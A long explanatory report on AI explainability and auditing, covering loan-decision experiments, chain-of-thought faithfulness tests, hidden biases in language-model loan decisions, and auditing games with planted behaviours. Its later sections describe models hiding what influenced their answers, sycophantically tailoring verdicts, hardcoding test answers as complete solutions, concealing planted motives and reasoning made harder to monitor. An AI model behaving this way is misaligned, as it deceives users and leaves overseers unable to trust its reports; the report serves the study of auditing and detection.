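An explanation can reveal unfairness only if someone looks at it, and people with money at stake may prefer not to. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked online participants to act as loan officers for a private US lender. They saw two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI system rated as riskier. Their choices could determine who received real $10,000 loans.

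Some participants got a fixed $0.50 bonus, while others got $1.00 only if the loan was repaid, which gave them the same incentive as the lender. Participants could choose whether to see the AI's rating and, in many versions, whether to see an explanation of it. According to Chan's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), the most detailed explanation used SHAP to show how financial factors, race and gender had affected the rating.

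In an experiment by Chan, about 80% of participants chose to see the rating but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more willing than the others to see the rating and less willing to see the explanation, especially when told that it might involve race and gender. When Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details, the difference between the two groups almost vanished, which suggests that the first group had been avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than extra reading.

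Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, reports that the repayment bonus increased avoidance by 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%. Those figures imply that about 45% of people with a fixed bonus avoided the explanation, compared with 54% of those whose bonus depended on repayment. So indifference, or a wish to save time, accounts for more of the avoidance than the repayment bonus does.

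Seeing the explanation also had a limited effect. When it showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk rating, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally, a relative increase of 40.6%. That implies a rise from about 18% to 26%, so most participants who learned of the bias did not move towards equal treatment.

A second experiment found that people also undervalue explanations when fairness is not at issue. Participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high-risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They stated what they would pay to learn whether that was the reason, and then learned for free that the borrower had spent the time earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they could now disregard the label if the gap in employment had caused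 it. Yet the amount they offered fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan took them through the reasoning.

The participants were not professional lenders, and a dollar is a small incentive. A bank's staff have more to gain from profitable lending but also more to fear from being caught discriminating, so the effect could be larger or smaller in practice. Still, the experiment weakens the case for leaving such checks to the people who profit from the loans. An auditor can insist on seeing whether race affected the ratings, and can be paid the same whatever the result.

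### Faults that an audit can help to find

In later work, Power concedes that auditing "may be value-enhancing". Documentation and testing cost money, and many firms would do less of both if nobody asked for them. Under SR 26-2, for example, a good inventory of a bank's models contains enough information to understand their risks. Someone has to compile this inventory before anyone can notice that two departments rely on the same faulty data.

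The retinopathy experiments provide some evidence for this view. Grading produced one statistically significant improvement in quality: more explanations took account of how people would use the device, especially the general ones for nurses. To satisfy the grader, students had to write about limitations, possible harms and how to report them, so even those who only wanted to meet the requirements had to give these some thought. In the graded group, about a quarter of the explanations for nurses still ignored the device's setting, as did more than three quarters of those for patients.

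Some students also tested the model separately by age or gender, which is how a developer might discover that it misses disease in older women. Nahar and colleagues found that 21% of students in the first experiment reported results for subgroups, while Tjaden, in an earlier analysis, found that 50% used fairness or subgroup testing. But some who reported such results did not advise nurses to take more care with the groups for which the model did worse. The researchers also invented the patients' ages and genders, so the experiment can't show how often such tests find real faults.

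Records kept for an auditor can also help other people find errors. The fraud detection system described earlier handles about 4.2 million payments a day, of which 0.08% are fraudulent. It catches 83% of the frauds, and 71% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. It therefore flags roughly 3,900 payments a day, about 1,100 of them legitimate. When a customer complains, a compliance officer needs the log kept for the auditor to reconstruct that one decision. A developer can use the same log to count false alarms by type of shop and may find, for example, that half of them come from petrol stations.

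Documented cases from banks are much harder to find. None of these studies describes a validator who discovered a serious fault because a supervisor had demanded an explanation. Such cases could still be common, because banks rarely publish validation reports and have little reason to announce that they corrected a faulty model before using it.

A demand is probably more useful if a firm can fail to meet it. A bank can meet a demand to explain every refusal by running SHAP, whatever the chart shows. But to report how often the model is wrong for each age group, the bank has to run a test that the model may do badly on. Nahar and colleagues want policymakers to specify what counts as adequate evidence and to suggest methods, such as controlled experiments on whether an explanation works. To test the handout for the retinopathy device, a developer could give it to twenty patients and ask each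 what they should do next.

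## Written reasoning from language models as an explanation

A bank could also ask a language model to approve or refuse a loan application. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks much easier to use than a SHAP chart, because anyone can read how the model apparently weighed the applicant's income against her debts.

A chain of thought also differs from SHAP values in that it can be part of the computation that produces the decision. The software calculates SHAP values after the model has produced its score, so they can't have influenced it. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and whatever it has written so far becomes input for the next piece. If it writes that the applicant's debts equal 45% of her income, that figure can affect the decision that follows. But a model can also reach a refusal as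 soon as it has processed the application, and then write sentences that justify it.

An explanation requested after a model answers can't have helped produce the answer. If a loan officer asks the model why it refused an applicant, the model writes a new text with the refusal already in its input. The supporting details that chatbots give alongside their answers have a similar weakness. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out that these details describe why an answer is correct, which is not necessarily why the model gave it.

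### The hint test

To find out whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers often plant a hint and see whether the model admits to using it.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so researchers also measure how often this one picks C without the hint.
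4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. If it argues for C purely from the facts of the question, it has left out what changed the answer.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the early results. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models justified their answers without mentioning what had influenced them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. When these models relied on a hint they had been given, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

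Newer models still leave hints out, though some do so much more than others. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model got 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer correctly, with a wrong answer planted in a data tag beside the question. The researchers calculated

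$$\Delta = \text{share of hinted answers given without mentioning the hint} - \text{share given when there was no hint},$$

where both shares are of all the questions. The result was above zero for every model. It ranged from 0.03 for two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B, to 0.38 for GPT-5.5.

The figure for GPT-5.5 may be high partly because OpenAI, like several other developers, shows outsiders only a summary of a model's reasoning. The full text may have mentioned a hint that the summary left out. An outside auditor would also see only the summary, so they could not check whether this had happened.

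### Hidden influences on loan decisions

Loan applications contain details that shouldn't affect the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for details that changed a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. They tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, as well as on hiring and university admissions.

A separate language model read 30 of the applications and suggested factors that might matter, such as religion or writing style. For each factor, it wrote two versions of an application, one with the factor and one without. The researchers then compared the tested model's decisions on the two versions and checked whether it had cited the factor as a reason. They called a factor a hidden bias if its effect was statistically significant and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the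 decision changed.

In one example, two versions of an application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, refused the first version because it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern. It approved the second, where it treated the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. It did not cite religion as a reason in either case. Across all the applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

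In the loan task, five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points, and their written reasoning usually didn't mention it. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by up to 4.8 points. These effects are small, and the edited applications may have differed in ways the researchers didn't intend. But the researchers also told a model to apply a secret bias in 40 tests, and the method detected it in 34.

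An auditor who read the reasoning for a single application would have found a sensible argument about debt. She could discover the bias only by changing the application and comparing the decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same method for models explained with SHAP. However, it can't find a bias unless a person, or the language model used to suggest factors, proposes testing for it.

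A mention of a factor doesn't show whether the factor affected the decision either. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it sometimes added that such details were "irrelevant to financial underwriting". An auditor would have to run the same comparison to find out whether that was true.

How the model receives the information also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models questions on subjects such as refugee resettlement, along with evidence of the user's own views. For every model, this evidence appeared in the user's message in some tests and in the output of a software tool, such as a search of the user's emails, in others. They then checked the reasoning for a stated decision to tailor the answer to those views.

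All 15 models stated this less often when the evidence came through a tool. Among answers that matched the user's views, the difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The models were also less open when they had to infer the user's views from raw documents than when a summary stated them. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them more open.

Gema and colleagues also used another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect the tailored answers. With access to the reasoning, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The reasoning added only 0.01 to 0.02 to the score when the evidence was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the evidence came through a tool. A bank's system would probably also fetch an applicant's records through a tool, although the experiment concerned users' opinions rather than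 applicants' characteristics.

### Training a model to admit what influenced it

Developers can train a model to reveal more about how hints affect its answers. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) proposes a method in which a second model reads the first model's reasoning and predicts how the first model would answer a changed version of the question. Training rewards reasoning that leads to a correct prediction. In the hint test, the changed version is the same question without the hint, so the second model has to infer from the reasoning whether the hint affected the answer.

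On one set of logic problems, the share of hint-influenced answers that the second model caught rose from 12% to 87% after training, with false alarms below 3%. In another test, training made the model more open about deferring to the user but did not stop it from deferring. Someone asked whether it was wrong to have eaten her husband's last doughnut, and the prompt suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model called it a minor matter and agreed. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still answered no.

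The benefit almost disappeared on more general questions, where the changed version might ask which item is least common instead of most common, or ask about a different substance. On four datasets, training had raised the scores for detecting hints by 31 to 48 points, but it raised the accuracy of predictions on general questions by about 2 points. The scales differ because the score for hints balances detections against false alarms, but that can't account for such a large gap. On two of the four datasets, even the small gain came from changes in the model's answers, not from better reasoning.

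Hase and Potts also measured how much the reasoning helped before any training. On two datasets, a model that read it predicted the answers to changed questions only 1.5 points more accurately than one that saw just the original answer. They had chosen questions on which the two models disagreed about the correct answer, so the reasoning could have improved the predictions much more. This result is more discouraging than a failed hint test for an auditor who wants to know how a model will treat the next applicant.

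Training on hints didn't improve performance on general questions, and it helped little with hints that argued against an option instead of for one. A developer who reports a high score on the hint test may therefore have taught the model to disclose only one kind of influence. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable can even make the reasoning less informative while the unwanted behaviour continues, as Dhoot and colleagues note.

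### What readers notice in flawed reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice flaws in a model's written reasoning. They recruited 800 participants online and showed each one a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers had checked that the original reasoning was sound. In most cases they then removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied how confident the wording was.

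Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
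| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest flaw to notice. Even when the reasoning was sound, 15.5% of people reported an error, and removing a step raised that figure by only 24 points. Missing steps are also common. Park and colleagues examined ordinary reasoning from six models and found that between 56% and 68% of it left out something important. Some of these gaps may be harmless, because people also skip steps that seem too obvious to state.

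Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). People who missed a planted error trusted the system almost as much (3.12) as people who had read sound reasoning (3.23). Those who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99. Confident wording reduced the share of people who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5% but barely affected trust or agreement.

The correlation doesn't prove that agreeing with a verdict makes people trust the system. Noticing an error could lower both agreement and trust, and someone who likes AI might rate both highly. Moral questions are also a hard test because readers can't look up the right answer, but the researchers asked everyone directly whether there was an error, which probably made people more careful than usual.

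An auditor could ask another language model to check the reasoning, but six models caught only 30% to 68% of the missing steps, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. In a separate test, telling the checker to look specifically for missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the checker then also found fault with half of the sound reasoning.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional language model. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they gave people something to check.

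### When the model has to write out its steps

The best argument for reading a model's chain of thought is that the model sometimes can't reach the answer without it. Most people need to write down intermediate results to multiply two five-digit numbers. If a language model has the same limitation, its intermediate steps have to appear in the text, where an auditor can read them. Scott Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and supported it with tests on Google's Gemini models.

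Dhoot and colleagues repeated the tests on their eleven models, replacing the simple hint with one that the model had to work out. For example, the hint might give the answer as the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. With letters numbered from A = 0, X is 23 and D is 3. Their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C.

Most models rarely followed these harder hints without showing the calculation. The figure for GPT-5.5 fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the hints but almost always wrote out the calculation. Qwen3.5-122B was the clearest exception, at 0.17, but it received a different kind of puzzle. The experiment can't show whether the models couldn't solve the hints silently or became less willing to use them once they had written out the steps.

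Models also differ in what they can do without written reasoning. When multiplying large numbers without it, GPT-5.5 lost between 44 and 56 percentage points of accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.8 lost at most 12. An auditor therefore can't assume that if one model needs written reasoning for a task, another model or a later version of the same model will need it too. More encouragingly, the models often wrote out their reasoning even when they didn't need to.

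This argument is weak for the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found. A model needs no calculation to treat an applicant differently because of her religion, so it can do so without writing that reason down. The argument is much stronger for misconduct that takes planning, such as working out how to get around a security control.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, provide more direct evidence that reasoning matters on hard problems. They stopped small language models after each step of their reasoning, let them finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often they reached the same final answer as before. The importance of step $t$ is

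$$A_t = Q_t - V_t,$$

where $V_t$ is the share of runs that reach that answer when restarted just before the step, and $Q_t$ is the share when restarted just after it. On competition mathematics, nearly every response contained at least one step that clearly changed the chances. On easier problems, fewer did, which suggests that the model often knew the answer before it began to write.

Readers can't easily tell which steps in a model's written reasoning affect its answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote a sentence questioning its setup, which had no effect on its chances of reaching its final answer. It later wrote a sentence questioning whether it had misplaced a point, then found a wrong sign, and the chances rose from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look almost equally important. Language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell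 well short of the best achievable score.

People can be very good at checking short, plain reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted single errors in GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems and had 50 participants check the solutions. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported errors in only 7.7% of the correct solutions. When the model gave its answer directly, they found the error 60% of the time, though direct answers have few steps in which to locate an error. Participants slightly preferred a format that set out a plan first, but they found only 57.1% of the errors with it.

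These readers did far better than those in the experiment by Park and colleagues, probably in large part because the tasks were different. Readers can work out the right answer to an arithmetic problem themselves. The planted errors were wrong calculations and false premises, not missing steps. Each participant judged each format only once, so the 95.5% comes from fewer than 50 judgements.

The solutions were also short, averaging about four steps, whereas a reasoning model can write hundreds. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to diagnose long chains of thought described them as repetitive and hard to follow. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that faulty steps seldom affect a model's final answer. The model often abandons the line of reasoning that contains them. An auditor could therefore find a real mistake in the text that did not affect the decision.

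Developers nevertheless rely on chains of thought to catch misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring them can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the tiny benefit that Gema and colleagues measured, because a model can tailor an opinion to the user without planning. But Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that this monitoring may not remain useful if training changes or systems get larger.

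OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

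## Auditors searching language models for hidden behaviours

An auditor who cannot rely on a language model's written reasoning can question the model in unusual ways or examine the numbers it computes internally. To find out which methods work, researchers play auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. They measure a tool by its uplift, which is how much more often auditors succeed with it than without it.

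Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced these games in 2025. Their model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). All of these habits came from a hidden motive to do whatever the model had learned the automated scorer in its training would wrongly reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the motive.

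People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which could play thousands of times.

### Fourteen planted behaviours

Researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, another is inventing citations about AI safety, and a third is writing code that contains only the expected test answers and presenting it as a complete solution. For each behaviour there are four models, which differ in how they learned the behaviour and how firmly they resist admitting it, making 56 models in total.

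The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the test model and set that model's instructions. The researchers tried 13 configurations, 12 of which gave the investigator one extra tool, and played 896 games with each. At the end of each game, the investigator submitted ten guesses, and it won if another language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The table shows some of the results.

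| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Fixed opening words, prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, prompts from the investigator | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

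The three best tools make a model write something other than a normal reply: a continuation of raw text, the user's next message, or a reply that starts with words the investigator has chosen. These techniques helped only when a second language model wrote many different prompts and returned all the results together.

One model with a planted behaviour gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this in ordinary chat. When the tool made the model write users' messages, the model wrote messages from made-up users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 games on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

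The 58.0% figure depends heavily on how the researchers made the models. Half of them learned their behaviour from documents that described it, so asking them to continue a document is a good way to bring it out. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% of games on the easiest group of these models. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden behaviour would resemble. The scoring was also generous, since an auditor with ten guesses would still have to find out which one was right.

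### What an auditor sees inside a model

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each token (a word or part of one). Three kinds of tool turn these activations into something an auditor can read.

With a sparse autoencoder, an auditor can pick a word in a conversation and see a list of labels for the concepts that were most active there, such as "AI governance" or "criticism of government".

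An activation oracle answers an auditor's questions about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a model gives hints about a secret word, "tree", which it must never write. The auditor selects the activations from part of the conversation and asks about the model's goal or the secret word, and the oracle replies in a sentence.

A natural-language autoencoder, or NLA, writes a few short paragraphs about a model's activations at one token, without being asked a specific question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes applying one to Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyme beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's text for the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and Claude went on to end the next line with "rabbit".

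An NLA consists of two language models. One describes the activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards them for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers report as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $h$ is the original list of numbers, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average list. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

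A good score does not prove that the description is true. Before this training, the describing model learns to write from Claude's summaries, which are guesses about what the activations contain. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested an NLA that started from implausible statements instead. It reconstructed the activations nearly as well, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. An NLA's text may therefore sound sensible because the summaries it first learned from did.

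Better evidence comes from editing the description and checking whether the model's output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the NLA's description to a mouse, converted the edited text back into numbers and used the difference to alter Claude's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, so the description had captured something that affected the output, at least in this example.

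NLAs also invent details. One described a passage as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but cannot check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

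AuditBench included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and three other tools that read or alter activations. On the easiest group of models, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations but with weaker resistance to questioning, the rate stayed at about 34%. On the two most resistant groups, the rate was 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points lower than with chat alone.

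### Why an investigator misses evidence it has

Some of these tools produced useful evidence, but the investigator did not use it to reach a correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap".

Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the games that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it. When it could choose the opening words of the model's reply, it often picked words the model would probably have written anyway.

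Other tools distracted the investigator. Honesty steering shifts a model's activations towards a pattern associated with honest answers, but the altered models often falsely confessed to misconduct, and the investigator followed these false leads. The summaries of test conversations came from Petri, a program that mostly tests dramatic scenarios such as sabotage. In 64 games with a model that agreed with users' mistakes, the summaries helped the investigator find the behaviour 41 times, up from 17. But in 64 games with a model that had a hidden concern for animal welfare, it found the concern only 37 times, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries and asked far fewer questions of its own.

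Even clear evidence did not always lead to the right hypothesis. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder produced the label "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked whether the model was copying in the test answers. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had a similar difficulty with heatmaps that highlighted bones instead of lungs.

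A sparse autoencoder did help with a model that criticised AI regulation. In the easiest version, the investigator identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 games with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder's labels about regulation prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. However, this model was one of 12 on which the researchers had developed their tools, and the two best prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16 games.

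A stronger investigator might make better use of the same evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as AI agents improve. Until then, checking that a tool's output contains a clue is a poor substitute for measuring whether anyone finds the answer using the tool.

### Secrets and motives that the tools recovered

Activation oracles did better in simpler games. On models that hide a secret word, the oracle that Karvonen and colleagues trained found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. On models that follow a secret instruction, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind on three of four auditing tasks.

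These gains are real, and the oracle needed only one question, whereas earlier methods used pipelines that people had tuned for each task. But the researchers knew there was a secret and could ask about it. An auditor who didn't suspect one would not know to ask for a hidden word.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the model from the original 2025 game again, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. To win, the auditor had to discover that the model knew its habits exploited errors in the automated scorer. According to Anthropic, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other tools that read activations.

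In a typical successful audit, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that the reply included chocolate, and read the NLA's text for that reply. The text described the chocolate as an example of known biases in the scorer. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them.

The result is encouraging because the auditor had no access to the model's training data, which earlier successes had depended on. When the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, searching for "reward model" often found the answer almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found.

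A language model computes activations in a series of layers, and the results also depended on which layer the NLA read. Explanations from NLAs that read a later layer did not mention the scorer. The researchers knew from earlier work which layer to read, but an auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to try several.

At a success rate of 13%, five independent audits would have about an even chance of producing at least one correct report, and someone would then have to recognise it among the wrong ones.

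### Predicting what a changed prompt would do

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to read from activations. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the same three kinds of tool on behaviours that nobody had planted. They judged an explanation by whether it helps someone predict how the model would respond to a changed prompt.

In one example, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than its first input, then adds its second input. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that the function returns a number from 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses.

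The names "max" and "min" suggest limits, but the function does not use its inputs as limits. When an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. This is strong evidence that the names caused the error.

The researchers built a system called CHIVE to run such experiments automatically. It works as follows.

1. Collect 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations.
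2. Look for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt.
3. Edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collect 30 new responses each time and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Check whether the experiments support the proposed cause.

The researchers then turned each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they kept only edits that had changed it by at least 50 points, which made the claim true, or by at most 15, which made it false.

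Another language model, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also consult one of the three tools up to five times. The table shows how well the predictor separated true from false among 1,294 claims about Gemma. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
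|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini perform considerably worse. The researchers got the same result for a second test model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more consultations made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 try overnight to find better instructions for using the tools.

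The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but it rarely connected them. The NLA's text explicitly identified the cause for only three of 479 true claims. It contained weaker hints for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but these mostly repeated information already available to the predictor in the conversation.

Reading the NLA's text also made Claude Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

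The tools could help in individual cases. Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot write text. The predictor estimated the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt explicitly required the chatbot to answer in natural language. It lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25 because nothing in the NLA's text suggested that Gemma had registered MiniLM's limitation. Lowering the estimate was correct, because Gemma kept recommending the same kind of model.

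In another case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's text for that word was about famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would not matter, so it lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32.

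The tools may have done better in auditing games because a planted motive can show up in activations as a topic that does not belong in the conversation, such as an automated scorer in a discussion of recipes. The word "max" in the prompt caused Gemma's programming error, so the tools had no out-of-place topic to reveal.

### How far the negative result goes

Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read activations but not alter them or edit the prompt, since either would have amounted to running the experiment. This excluded steering. It also means that nobody knows how high a score was possible, because some effects may be unpredictable until someone tries them. They also kept only behaviours with a single, clear cause, and tested no tools that trace how one part of a model's computation affects another.

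The task is also a proxy. An auditor who wants to know whether renaming the inputs would prevent an error can rename them and check the model's output. A full CHIVE investigation cost about $2 in fees for the AI investigator, so an auditor who can query the model has little reason to use a less reliable method.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that these tools matter most when no experiment can settle a question, such as whether a model suspected that it was being tested. If a tool fails on questions with checkable answers, that is then a bad sign for how it will do on questions without them. This inference is reasonable but limited, because a tool could be bad at identifying which word in a prompt caused an error and still be good at detecting a suspicion that the model never wrote down. The researchers accept that tests on checkable questions are useful only to the extent that the two kinds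 of question overlap.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used data from the experiments to train two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change their own behaviour. Each model was trained on more than 36,000 claims.

They then tested the models on a task the training had not covered. A user described a quarrel and said who they thought was to blame, and the model had to predict whether its verdict would change if that opinion were removed. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in 9% of the others.

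The larger model was far more cautious. It correctly identified only 11% of the cases in which the opinion had mattered, up from none, and gave no false positives. On exam questions with planted hints, its detection rate rose from 19% to 45%. An auditor could give some weight to this model's answer when it is yes, but very little when it is no.

Hase and Potts found that training on hints barely helped with more general questions. The CHIVE results suggest that training on varied, natural behaviour generalises better, since both models improved on hints without being trained on them.

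The improvement does not seem to come from self-knowledge. When the researchers trained a different model on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well. They found the same with Llama 3.1 8B as the subject. An auditor could therefore train a separate model to make the predictions instead of relying on the audited model's honesty.

Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. These explanations helped weaker models predict the effect of an edit but misled stronger ones, because the explanations often gave a specific, confidently stated cause that was wrong.

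### Developers' audits before release

Anthropic used NLAs in several audits of its own models in 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to that language in the NLA's text long before the model switched to it. They suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

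This is one of the clearest cases of an explanation helping to trace a real fault, but the NLA may not have been necessary. Karvonen and colleagues described the language switching to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. Claude Opus 4.1 put the right one first in nine of ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 put it among its first three in six. Both models also did well on three other examples from the NLA study. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, the test suggests that auditors often need more help choosing between possible causes than thinking of them.

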